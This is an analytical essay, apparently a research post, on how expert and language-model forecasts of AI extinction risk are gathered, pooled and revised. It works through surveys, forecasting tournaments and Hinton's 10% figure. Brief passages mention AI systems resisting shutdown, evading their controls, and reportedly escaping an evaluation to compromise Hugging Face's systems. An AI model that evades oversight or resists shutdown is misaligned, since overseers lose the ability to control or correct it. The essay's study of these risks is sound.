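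A confidence interval doesn't show these differences either. For the general extinction question in 2023, the 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs only from about 15.0% to 17.4%. That interval describes how precisely the survey measured the average, but a reader could easily mistake it for agreement among researchers whose answers mostly range from 0% to 70%.

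For this reason, AI Impacts replaced the confidence interval in its charts of automation forecasts with a band containing the middle half of the individual forecasts. A band containing 95% of the forecasts would have covered almost the whole chart. A quarter of the experts gave automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048 a probability below 1%, and another quarter gave it a probability above 60%.

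Respondents did split into two camps on some of those forecasts. When asked whether every occupation would be automated by 2080 or 2100, many gave probabilities near 0% and many others near 100%. An average near the middle would describe a view that few of them held. Answers to the question about tasks did not split this way. Adamczewski used the median in his combined forecast because it gives the same result whether one pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability, but he had very low confidence that it improved on the mean.

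A median can also stay the same while opinions change. The ESPAI median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But when AI Impacts plotted every answer, it found that the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 50% chance had risen from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The mean then fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues.

Much of the uncertainty is within individual researchers. In the 2023 ESPAI, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. But the ESPAI does not ask for a range around the extinction estimate, so it doesn't show how firmly respondents hold that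 estimate.

Along with any pooled figure, organisers could publish the quartiles and the shares of answers that are zero, at least 10% and at least 50%. They should also choose the pooling method before they see the answers, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the most convenient result.

### When 241 language models agree

Whether close agreement is evidence that a group is right depends on how its members reached their answers. Language models are a useful test case because they give similar answers to the same question and probably learned about it from many of the same texts. For the November 2026 study *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk of the University of Jena asked 241 models from 33 developers the ESPAI's general extinction question, word for word. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered,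 without web access. Kauk compared the models' answers at their default settings with the AI researchers' answers from 2023.

| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

If the models had made 241 independent estimates, the mean would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 points. But that calculation is of little use if the models share mistakes. Suppose any two models' errors have a correlation of r. The average of n models is then only as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are equivalent to about two independent estimates, and adding thousands more would hardly help. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to fewer than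 ten.

We can't infer the correlation from the narrow spread, because a shared error moves all the answers together. If every model had been trained on texts that overstate the risk by 8 percentage points, the answers would all be 8 points too high and just as close together as they are now. Asking each model five times measures that model's answer more reliably, but it doesn't reveal a shared error or add evidence about extinction.

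The study contains some evidence of shared sources. About 18% of the models' explanations used words such as "survey", "expert" or "researcher". This is a rough measure, since the sources an explanation mentions may not be the ones the model relied on. The ESPAI question and its published results may also have been in the training data. Newer models' estimates varied less (a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 for models released before March 2026) but were not higher. If the models learned from published estimates, they didn't all repeat the 2023 survey's median of 5%. They may have combined it with higher figures from other sources, or produced 10% because it is a familiar round number.

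Kauk concludes that the models' position is "unlikely to be an independent judgment". He thinks it plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers align the models. That interpretation seems right, and it explains how the models could agree so closely on a question that divides the researchers. Kauk warns that AI systems may therefore give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

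Kauk points out two patterns that simple averaging would not explain. First, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads) to 13.2% at $16. Second, when models reasoned for longer, their best estimates stayed nearly the same, but the upper end of their 90% intervals rose. Kauk says the results would fit the possibility that capable models are beginning to understand what they can do, but do not show it. Price is an imperfect measure of capability, and newer models may simply share more training data.

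Shared sources also affect how the answers should be pooled. Extremising the models' median of 10% with an exponent of 1.5 would give 3.6%. This would treat the answers as if they reflected many separate pieces of evidence for a low risk. Neyman suspects that extremising makes less sense when forecasts are closer together, because the forecasters probably share more information. On that view, the models' answers are particularly unsuitable for extremising.

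Several surveys of researchers that each found a median of 5% are also weaker evidence than they appear if respondents remembered the earlier results. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar answers when developers leave published estimates out of their training data. Pollsters can't control what researchers have read, but they could ask respondents whether they had a published figure in mind and compare the answers of those who did and those who didn't.

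## Stating a position before there is enough evidence

Premature commitment means holding a position more firmly than the evidence warrants because one has stated it. For example, a respondent who writes on a form that the risk of extinction is 10% may hold that figure more firmly a minute later, although she has learned nothing new about AI. An observer can mistake this for several other things.

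| | Example |
|---|---|
| Premature commitment | She says 10% in an interview, then stays at 10% after reading a report that would have moved her to 20% if nobody had interviewed her. |
| Overconfidence | She says 99% on evidence that supports only 70%. |
| A strong prior | She says 1% and hardly moves after one alarming report, because she has already studied hundreds like it. |
| Acting decisively under doubt | She says 10%, expects to revise it soon, and cancels a product launch anyway. |

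An overconfident person's estimate is already wrong, but she may revise it as soon as she sees better evidence, whereas a prematurely committed person may start with a sensible estimate and then fail to revise it when she should. The prematurely committed person is harder to distinguish from someone with a strong prior, because neither changes her estimate much. Telling them apart requires knowing why each holds firm.

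### The same 10%, held loosely or firmly

Resilience is how little new evidence would change a credence. Suppose researchers regularly test whether new AI models resist being switched off. Anna and Ben both expect 10% of models to resist. Anna's belief follows a Beta(1, 9) distribution, roughly as if she had seen ten tests in which one model resisted. Ben's follows a Beta(100, 900), as if he had seen 1,000 tests in which 100 models resisted.

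With a Beta(a, b) distribution, the expected share is a ÷ (a + b). Each new model that resists adds 1 to a, and each one that doesn't adds 1 to b.

| New evidence | Anna, Beta(1, 9) | Ben, Beta(100, 900) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One test, and the model resists | 18.2% | 10.1% |
| One test, and the model doesn't resist | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Ten tests, and five models resist | 30% | 10.4% |
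| 1,000 tests, and 300 models resist | 29.8% | 20% |

A single resisting model nearly doubles Anna's figure, from 1 in 10 to 2 in 11, while Ben's only goes from 100 in 1,000 to 101 in 1,001. A poll that asked each of them for one number before that test would record 10% for both. That number is enough for somebody betting on the next test, but not for somebody deciding whether to pay for more tests, because Anna could learn a lot from ten more and Ben almost nothing.

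Ben's firmness is justified if he has seen about 1,000 tests. If he has seen only ten, he is reacting to new results as though he had a hundred times as much evidence as he has. That would be premature commitment if he does it because he once published the figure.

Extinction can't be observed repeatedly, so nobody can estimate its risk by counting cases. But researchers who give the same estimate can still differ in how far new evidence would move it. Two researchers might both put the risk at 10%, but if a model evaded its developers' controls for a month, one would go to 25% and the other to 11%.

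In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a claim's probability from its weight, the amount of evidence behind it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes was unsure how much weight should matter for decisions. In the late 1970s the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed the separate idea of resilience, which is how stable a probability would stay if one learned further facts. Probabilities with more weight are usually more resilient, though a stubborn person's estimate can be resilient with little evidence behind it.

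Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser later applied similar distinctions to advice for governments. They separate how good the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate might change with new information. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, and argue that forecasts of extinction from AI rest on weak evidence and that reasonable people disagree widely about them.

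### How stating a view can fix it

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard ran the classic experiment on commitment in 1955. Students judged which of three lines matched a standard line, an easy task alone. They sat in separate cubicles, where lights supposedly showed other students' answers, which were often unanimously wrong. Some students recorded their own judgement before the lights came on.

| What the student did first | Answers that followed the wrong majority |
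|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | about 25% |
| Wrote the answer on a pad and wiped it after each trial | about 16% |
| Wrote it on a sheet to be thrown away | about 6% |
| Wrote it on a sheet, to be signed and handed in | about 6% |

Writing an answer down made students much less likely to abandon it. Signing the sheet seems to have added nothing, so the commitment did not have to be public. Even writing an answer and wiping it away a moment later had some effect.

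Commitment helped the students in this experiment because their first judgements were nearly always correct and the pressure to change came from people who were wrong. First guesses about extinction are not as reliable. If a poll collects private answers before a discussion, respondents will probably be less likely to give in to the majority, but they may also be slower to accept a good argument.

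In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists in politics to forecast events such as the survival of governments, and to say in advance how much each outcome would change their underlying views. Those who were wrong generally changed their views less than they had said they would. Some argued that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, that the predicted event had almost happened, or that it was only delayed. Others said they had been right to err in that direction.

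Such defences are hard to dismiss because they can be true. A forecast of extinction with no deadline is especially easy to defend, because it could still come true as long as people exist.

An earlier number can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974 that people who saw a rigged wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25% for the share of United Nations members that were African. When the wheel stopped at 65, the median was 45%. If an irrelevant number can have this effect, a person's own considered estimate plausibly could too, and it would feel more legitimate, though the wheel experiment did not test that.

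Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters as a group may also become anchored to early estimates. Now that the XPT's medians are public, forecasters in a later tournament may start from them and make small adjustments, especially if the organisers reward them for predicting one another's answers. The range of forecasts could then narrow without any new evidence about AI.

Group labels may work in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor think that stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show one's identity and commitment to AI safety. If so, a person known as a "doomer" who lowers her estimate from 60% to 20% may seem to be leaving her friends, as may a known sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 10%. The label also fits people badly. Geoffrey Hinton told the Guardian, as relayed in 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), that he did not consider himself a doomer,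 though few public figures have warned of extinction more often.

None of these experiments studied people making forecasts about AI. The students were judging lines, Tetlock's experts worked on politics, and the effect of labels such as "doomer" is an inference from how people behave in groups generally. The closest evidence comes from the XPT, where, according to its report, "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. Commitment could explain that, but so could a lack of evidence strong enough to change anyone's mind, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. A follow-up study found that much of the disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview, which would keep people disagreeing even if they had never stated a number.

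An organiser could separate these explanations by randomly dividing forecasters into three groups. The first would publish estimates under their names, the second would write estimates privately, and the third would write nothing. All three would then read the same new evidence and give an estimate. If commitment matters, the first two groups' final estimates should be closer to their initial ones than the third group's estimates are.

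### When a career depends on the answer

A researcher who puts extinction risk at 10% in a poll can change her answer later with only some embarrassment. If she says that a particular approach to alignment will work, and then spends six years on it, she acquires skills, colleagues, students and funding that all depend on the approach. Abandoning it would then be hard even if nobody else knew her opinion.

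Barry Staw's 1976 experiment suggests that an early commitment can bias later judgement. Business students played executives who chose which of two company divisions got extra research money. They then learned how the division had done and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division about $13 million on average, while students who inherited the same failure from a previous executive gave it about $9 million. The evidence about the division was identical, so the difference came from having made the choice. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with alignment researchers. Their decisions are slower and better informed, but they also have far more at stake than students in a role-play.

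However, long commitment to a doubtful approach isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose there are three approaches, with a 30%, 20% and 10% chance of success, and one team per approach is enough to find out whether it works. If everybody works on the most promising approach, the field has a 30% chance of success. If teams try all three and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. So somebody should work on even the least promising approach, and may need several years to give it a fair trial.

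A researcher can pursue an approach without believing it will work. The trouble begins if her estimate of its chance of success rises from 10% to 60% because she has built a laboratory around it, or if a disappointing result that would have changed her mind in the first year no longer does in the sixth. Polls can add to this by asking researchers which approach they "believe in", since naming one could mean that it deserves a team or that it will succeed. Asking separately for the chance of success and for how many people should work on the approach would let her support the research without claiming it will succeed.

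### The argument for not giving governments a number

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection. They argue that nobody has enough evidence to state a probability of extinction that a government could use. Their argument has three premises about evidence and one about politics.

**Extinction from AI has no reference class.** A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to give a base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor treat similarity as a matter of degree. A coin toss has an excellent reference class, and for car insurance the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%. A country leaving the eurozone has no exact precedent, but it resembles other failed negotiations or broken agreements. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan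 and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* replies that people estimate other risks with very poor precedents, such as nuclear escalation. It quotes James Acton, who compared estimating that risk to predicting the 2024 American election using only the elections held before the electoral system changed in 1804. Acton still thinks it is worth trying, partly because forecasters have to ask which events would raise or lower the risk. That is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't make the resulting number reliable.

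The premise that there isn't enough evidence yet holds on the whole, but it has become weaker for the early steps towards a catastrophe. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* mentions that OpenAI's models got around their controls during an evaluation in July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Google has acknowledged that its agents entered three real companies' systems during a test. Researchers can now begin to count how often AI systems exceed their limits, but the step from such incidents to extinction still has no precedent. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating the trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, and that this estimate would describe current systems, not the future ones people fear.

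There is no accepted theory for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Some forecasters estimate when AI will match people by assuming it needs about as much computation as a human brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far weaker than those behind asteroid forecasts, and it doesn't address loss of control.

People have built models of the whole risk. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. But Bates stressed that "means are misleading" when the probabilities being combined are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and preferred to show the whole distribution. A model like this can show which uncertainties matter most, but somebody still has to guess the inputs, and a careful model might make those guesses look more scientific than they are.

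**Nobody can check how accurate forecasters are on extinction risk.** An excellent record of predicting elections would not make a forecaster believable if she announced that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, for very small risks, comparing even perfect records would take about a trillion forecasts. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that too few forecasts of when AI will match human abilities have resolved so far to check anyone's calibration.

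This premise is right about the final number but too strong if it means that outcomes provide no evidence. The trillion-forecast calculation compares people who differ only on events with a chance below 1%, but people who disagree about extinction sometimes disagree about nearer events too. In an example from *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, one person gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and another gives it 80%. Their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.04 if the attack happens, and 0.0001 and 0.64 if it doesn't. One event isn't enough to judge who understands AI better, but a few dozen could be. The method fails when people disagree only about what happens after the next few years, as some people with different worldviews do.

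The essay also claims that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster with a range of estimates should report the higher end. A footnote in AI as Normal Technology says, more carefully, that she should report the mean of her distribution. In a lopsided distribution, the mean can be well above the median. Anna's Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 10% but a median of 7.4%. The effect is real but modest here, and it comes from the shape of her beliefs rather than from exaggeration.

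**A government must be able to justify its restrictions.** This premise connects the others to policy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, including estimates of extinction risk that have no method behind them.

Grace replies that a government that leaves a technology alone is also betting on a guess. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on the essay. Its authors say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but Englander finds it hard to see how they can be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. He would accept policies that are beneficial even if the risk is negligible, but wants them to be beneficial if the risk is high as well. In another footnote, the authors answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

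That answer is a political judgement about who should have to prove what, and no evidence about AI could establish it. Grace is right that guessing is unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that a government should use a survey's median as its guess, and she doesn't claim that it should. In the FAQ for AI Impacts, she calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and says that more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact figures. Both sides therefore agree that a government shouldn't set policy by the difference between 5% and 10%. But Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply present researchers' combined answers. That goes too far, because such a survey is good evidence of how worried researchers are, and policymakers may reasonably want to know why they are worried.

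Another problem would remain even if forecasters were perfect. Another reader of the essay pointed out that it is unclear how a p(doom) figure accounts for what people do to reduce the risk. One researcher may say 2% because she thinks alignment is easy, and another may say 2% because she expects governments to impose strict controls in time. If a minister took both answers as a reason not to act, the second forecast would be wrong. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, which ask how the forecast would change under one policy or another. The answers would still be guesses, but they would bear directly on the decision the government has to make.

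### Hinton's 10%

On 9 September 2026 Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton whether he thought the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years was above 10%. He answered that nobody knows how to estimate it but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Derbyshire repeated the figure without the qualification, and he said yes.

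Hinton can consistently say that nobody can estimate the risk and then estimate it, if his estimate is a credence with low resilience, like Anna's. He would presumably accept 10% if he had to give a number, but would expect good evidence to move it a long way. According to International Business Times, he had earlier told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

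Another part of the interview is harder to defend. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton called it "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. If he meant that nobody has enough evidence to be sure the risk is that low, he was consistent. But if he meant that 1% is foolish as a best guess, he implied that somebody does know something about how to estimate the risk, which the XPT's superforecasters, with their median of 0.38%, apparently did not. His reason was that people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. That supports a wide range of estimates, including both 1% and 10%.

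The 10% figure came from the question, which was based on Hubinger's post, so it might have anchored Hinton's answer. That can't fully explain his answer, because he had used about the same number before. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* traces his 10% to 2023 and gives his more recent figure as 10–20% over the next few decades. After repeating a number for three years, he could be prematurely committed to it. But he freely calls it a gut feeling, and he has changed his mind about the timing, as 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) reports. His critics and interviewers seem more attached to the exact figure than he is.

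Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, objected that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). He is right, and Hinton had said much the same. But Huang puts the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at 0%, a forecast that is far more certain than Hinton's and based on no better method. The two forecasts also cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to.

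Hinton later explained why he gave a number. In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he says that anyone told a bus had a 10% chance of crashing would not get on it, and that the point of giving numbers is to say the risk is serious. The number doesn't have to be precise for that purpose, since a passenger would also refuse to board at 5% or 20%. But she would also ask how the person who warned her knew. And she would lose little by waiting for the next bus, while slowing AI development could delay useful medicines and much else. The example is a better argument for inspecting the brakes, which for AI means looking for evidence about the risk. If 10% is a guess that good evidence could move to 1% or 40%, looking for that evidence is very valuable.

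### Keeping an answer open to change

The simplest remedy is to ask for a range along with the number. Anna's middle 90% runs from about 0.6% to 28% and Ben's from about 8.5% to 11.6%, so readers could see that Ben is more certain. An unsure option helps people who can't give even a range. Both options let respondents answer publicly while leaving room to change their minds.

She can also say in advance what would change her mind. She can check her answer with arithmetic, because her estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she expects to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose she puts the probability of extinction at 10%, gives a 40% chance that a certain warning sign will appear within a year, and says that it would raise her estimate to 16%. Its absence must then lower her estimate to 6%, since 0.4 × 16% + 0.6 × 6% = 10%. If the year passes without the warning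 sign and she still says 10%, she should be able to name other evidence that raised her estimate, or else she is holding on to her old answer. Tetlock used a similar comparison to identify experts who failed to update.

The check can also find mistakes as soon as people answer. In the power-grid example, the less worried person starts with an estimate of one in a million, gives the cyberattack a 1% chance, and says an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand estimate already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times her starting figure. To be consistent, she would have to either raise her current estimate or go no higher than one in 10,000 after an attack.

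Organisations can set similar conditions for a whole plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Before an experiment, an alignment team could likewise write down which result would lead it to move people off its main approach. People who don't depend on the approach should set these conditions, or at least be able to see them, because a team can always argue that a bad result only means it is too early to judge.

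Dating an answer may also make it easier to revise. If a respondent answers "10% as of October 2026, to be reviewed in April", everyone expects a new figure, so a change looks like a routine update rather than a retreat. The students who wiped their pads gave in to the majority more often than those who kept a sheet, which suggests that people are less bound by temporary answers. An organiser has to save the old answers to measure change, but doesn't have to show them to respondents before they reconsider.

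The organiser can also delay the question. Before voting on which alignment approach will work, a team might spend a month listing experiments that would distinguish between the approaches, then wait for the first results. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that forecasters work on nearer milestones instead of extinction, which at least produces answers that can be checked.

Waiting for more evidence has a downside when others must decide in the meantime. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* recounts that on 15 December 2021, the first hundred forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecast rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while one news outlet was still telling readers there would be no invasion. The invasion began on 24 February. Forecasters had treated the early figures as provisional and revised them as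 troops arrived and reports came in. If Metaculus had waited for clear evidence before asking, nobody would have committed to a wrong number in December, but the forecast would have come too late for anyone to prepare.

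## How far stated forecasts have moved

It is hard to tell whether a forecaster has revised her estimate too much or too little without knowing what evidence she has seen. But one can use probability theory to calculate how much a consistent forecaster should expect to revise her estimate.

### A yardstick for changing one's mind

A consistent forecaster's estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to have later, so she can't expect it to move in a known direction. She can still expect it to move, and Augenblick and Rabin (2019) calculate by how much in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They square each change in a person's estimate and add up the squares, so a move from 10% to 20% counts as 0.1², or 0.01. By the time the question resolves, the expected total is p(1 − p), where p is her first estimate.

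If a forecast starts at 10% and is updated rationally until the question is resolved, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on average. Nine moves of ten points would produce that total, as would 900 moves of one point.

Her expected next estimate equals her current one, so the expected square of the change is the expected square of the next estimate minus the square of the current one. When we add up these expected squared changes, the middle terms cancel, leaving the expected square of the last estimate minus p². The last estimate is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both numbers equal their own squares, so the expected square of the last estimate is p, the chance of the event. The total is therefore p − p².

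The 0.09 is an average, and most people who start at 10% will have a total well below 0.09. Suppose a forecaster learns nothing until the answer arrives. Nine times in ten she drops from 10% to 0%, and her squared movement totals 0.01. One time in ten she jumps to 100%, and it totals 0.81. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. So a forecaster who has hardly moved may be consistent, and Augenblick and Rabin show that no single record of small movements can prove that she isn't. Too much movement is easier to detect, though not by much. Since a consistent forecaster's total can't be negative and averages 0.09, it can exceed 1.8 at most 5% of the time, and reaching 1.8 would take 180 moves of ten points.

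The test works better on many forecasts at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their estimates moved about 20% more than they should have, and people who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the same test to compare how people respond to evidence of different strengths. As the title indicates, people can overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, so a forecaster who constantly adjusts her estimate may still respond too little to an important report.

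Only a partial test is possible for extinction forecasts, because the question won't resolve while anyone is around to score them. Before resolution, the expected movement in a forecast equals the expected fall in the forecaster's uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), where p is the probability she gives. For example, a forecaster at 10% might have a one-third chance of moving to 20% and a two-thirds chance of moving to 5%.

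| New estimate | Squared change | Fall in p(1 − p) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0100 | −0.0700 | 0.0800 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0425 | −0.0400 |

The differences cancel on average (one third of 0.08 is two thirds of 0.04), but an observer sees only one of the two outcomes. The forecaster seems to have moved too much if the estimate goes to 20%, and too little if it goes to 5%. Only a large collection of forecasts would show whether the differences cancel. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when the squared changes add up to at least 3, which would take about 33 people who started at 10% and moved by the expected amount. Even that assumes the people see different evidence, and forecasters of AI risk mostly read the same news.

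Forecasts of dates are even harder to judge. The economists prove that if a person reports only her expected value for a quantity, such as a year, any sequence of reports could come from a consistent forecaster, because nobody knows how wide a range she had in mind. A median date can even move in a direction known in advance. For example, someone who gives AI a 60% chance of matching people in 2030 and a 40% chance of doing so in 2100 has a median of 2030. When she learns which date is right, her median will either stay at 2030 or move to 2100.

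### Months of argument in the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to test whether long debate would bring the forecasts of experts and superforecasters closer together. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then combined these into mixed teams, and finally showed each team another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as for accurate predictions of one another's forecasts.

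In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the tournament had separate questions about extinction and about catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. For all causes together, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' median forecasts by 2100 as 6% for extinction and 20% for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' as 1% and 9%. These medians and those for extinction caused by AI (3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters) come from the end of the tournament, when the two groups had barely moved towards each other.

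This measure can't show that the experts failed to update, though it looks as if they did. An expert who starts at 3% has an expected total movement, in squared changes, of 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. If she had given in completely and adopted 0.38%, her squared change would have been about 0.0007, roughly 2% of that total. For a small probability, nearly all the expected movement comes from the rare case in which the danger turns out to be real.

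Some of the tournament's short-term questions have now resolved, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. This favours the experts on the speed of progress, but it doesn't show which group was better calibrated overall, because an average over only the outcomes that occurred favours whoever expected more to happen. A superforecaster could also accept that she was wrong about the benchmarks and still think that people would keep control of much better systems.

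In a later contest, too, near-term accuracy had little connection with longer-run views. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland describes how 413 people's forecasts for 2025 turned out. The median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. People who expected machines to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so one year of benchmark scores gave neither group much reason to change its view.

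### A search for the decisive disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format, in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk worked together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20% in the concerned group, all experts, and 0.12% in the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other by the end.

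Apart from extinction, the definition covered only a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. To check whether this strict definition explained the disagreement, the organisers also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%.

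The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But one of the top cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

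Both sides can expect the gap to close, even though no participant can expect their own estimate to move in a known direction, because each side expects the evidence to move the other. A concerned participant may think METR will probably find the dangerous abilities. The average of her possible future estimates is still 20%, because her estimate would rise slightly if METR found them and fall if it didn't. But she expects the sceptics to be surprised and raise theirs. A sceptic who thinks METR will find nothing expects the concerned group to lower theirs.

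If 95% of the disagreement would remain after the best near-term evidence, most of it must concern what happens later. The groups' answers about a longer period support this. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years. This question counted major falls in population and very low reported well-being as well as extinction, so we can't tell whether the longer period or the broader definition made the groups' answers closer. Still, sceptics who say 0.12% for the shorter-term question and 30% for this one don't think AI is harmless. They probably expect the worst effects to take longer or to stop short of a permanent collapse.

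The result also limits how far anyone should expect the next few years of news to move forecasts. A sceptic who hears in 2030 that AI systems can evade shutdown, and raises her forecast from 0.12% to 1%, may have responded exactly as she said she would. She would still look as if she had ignored the evidence to someone whose forecast is 20%.

### An hour of persuasion at Harvard

Forecasts moved further and much faster at the Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin wrote the study with Soares, whose persuasiveness it measured.

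*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom answered the same anonymous questions before and after. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. But most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

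| How much they already knew about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew less changed their forecasts more, as we would expect if their initial estimates were easily changed by new information and they were hearing most of the arguments for the first time. All the groups had started at similar levels. The apparent reversal among the self-described experts comes from only two people.

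The changes are less precise than they look, because attendees chose among seven ranges and each answer was counted as the midpoint of its range. A change from 59% to 61% would be counted as a change from 50% to 70%, and a change from 41% to 59% as no change. Such errors partly cancel across 89 people, but the 6-point average could easily be off by a point or two.

The audience was also unusual. People who attend a talk with that title are already interested, and their mean forecast was three times that of the researchers in the 2023 ESPAI. Unlike the ESPAI respondents, they were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the mean rise across all 129 first-survey respondents would be 4.4 points. If some of them left because the talk put them off, the rise could be smaller still.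 The study had no comparison group and no follow-up weeks later, so the rise may have been brief. Attendees also knew that the organisers would compare their answers, which may have encouraged some to report a change.

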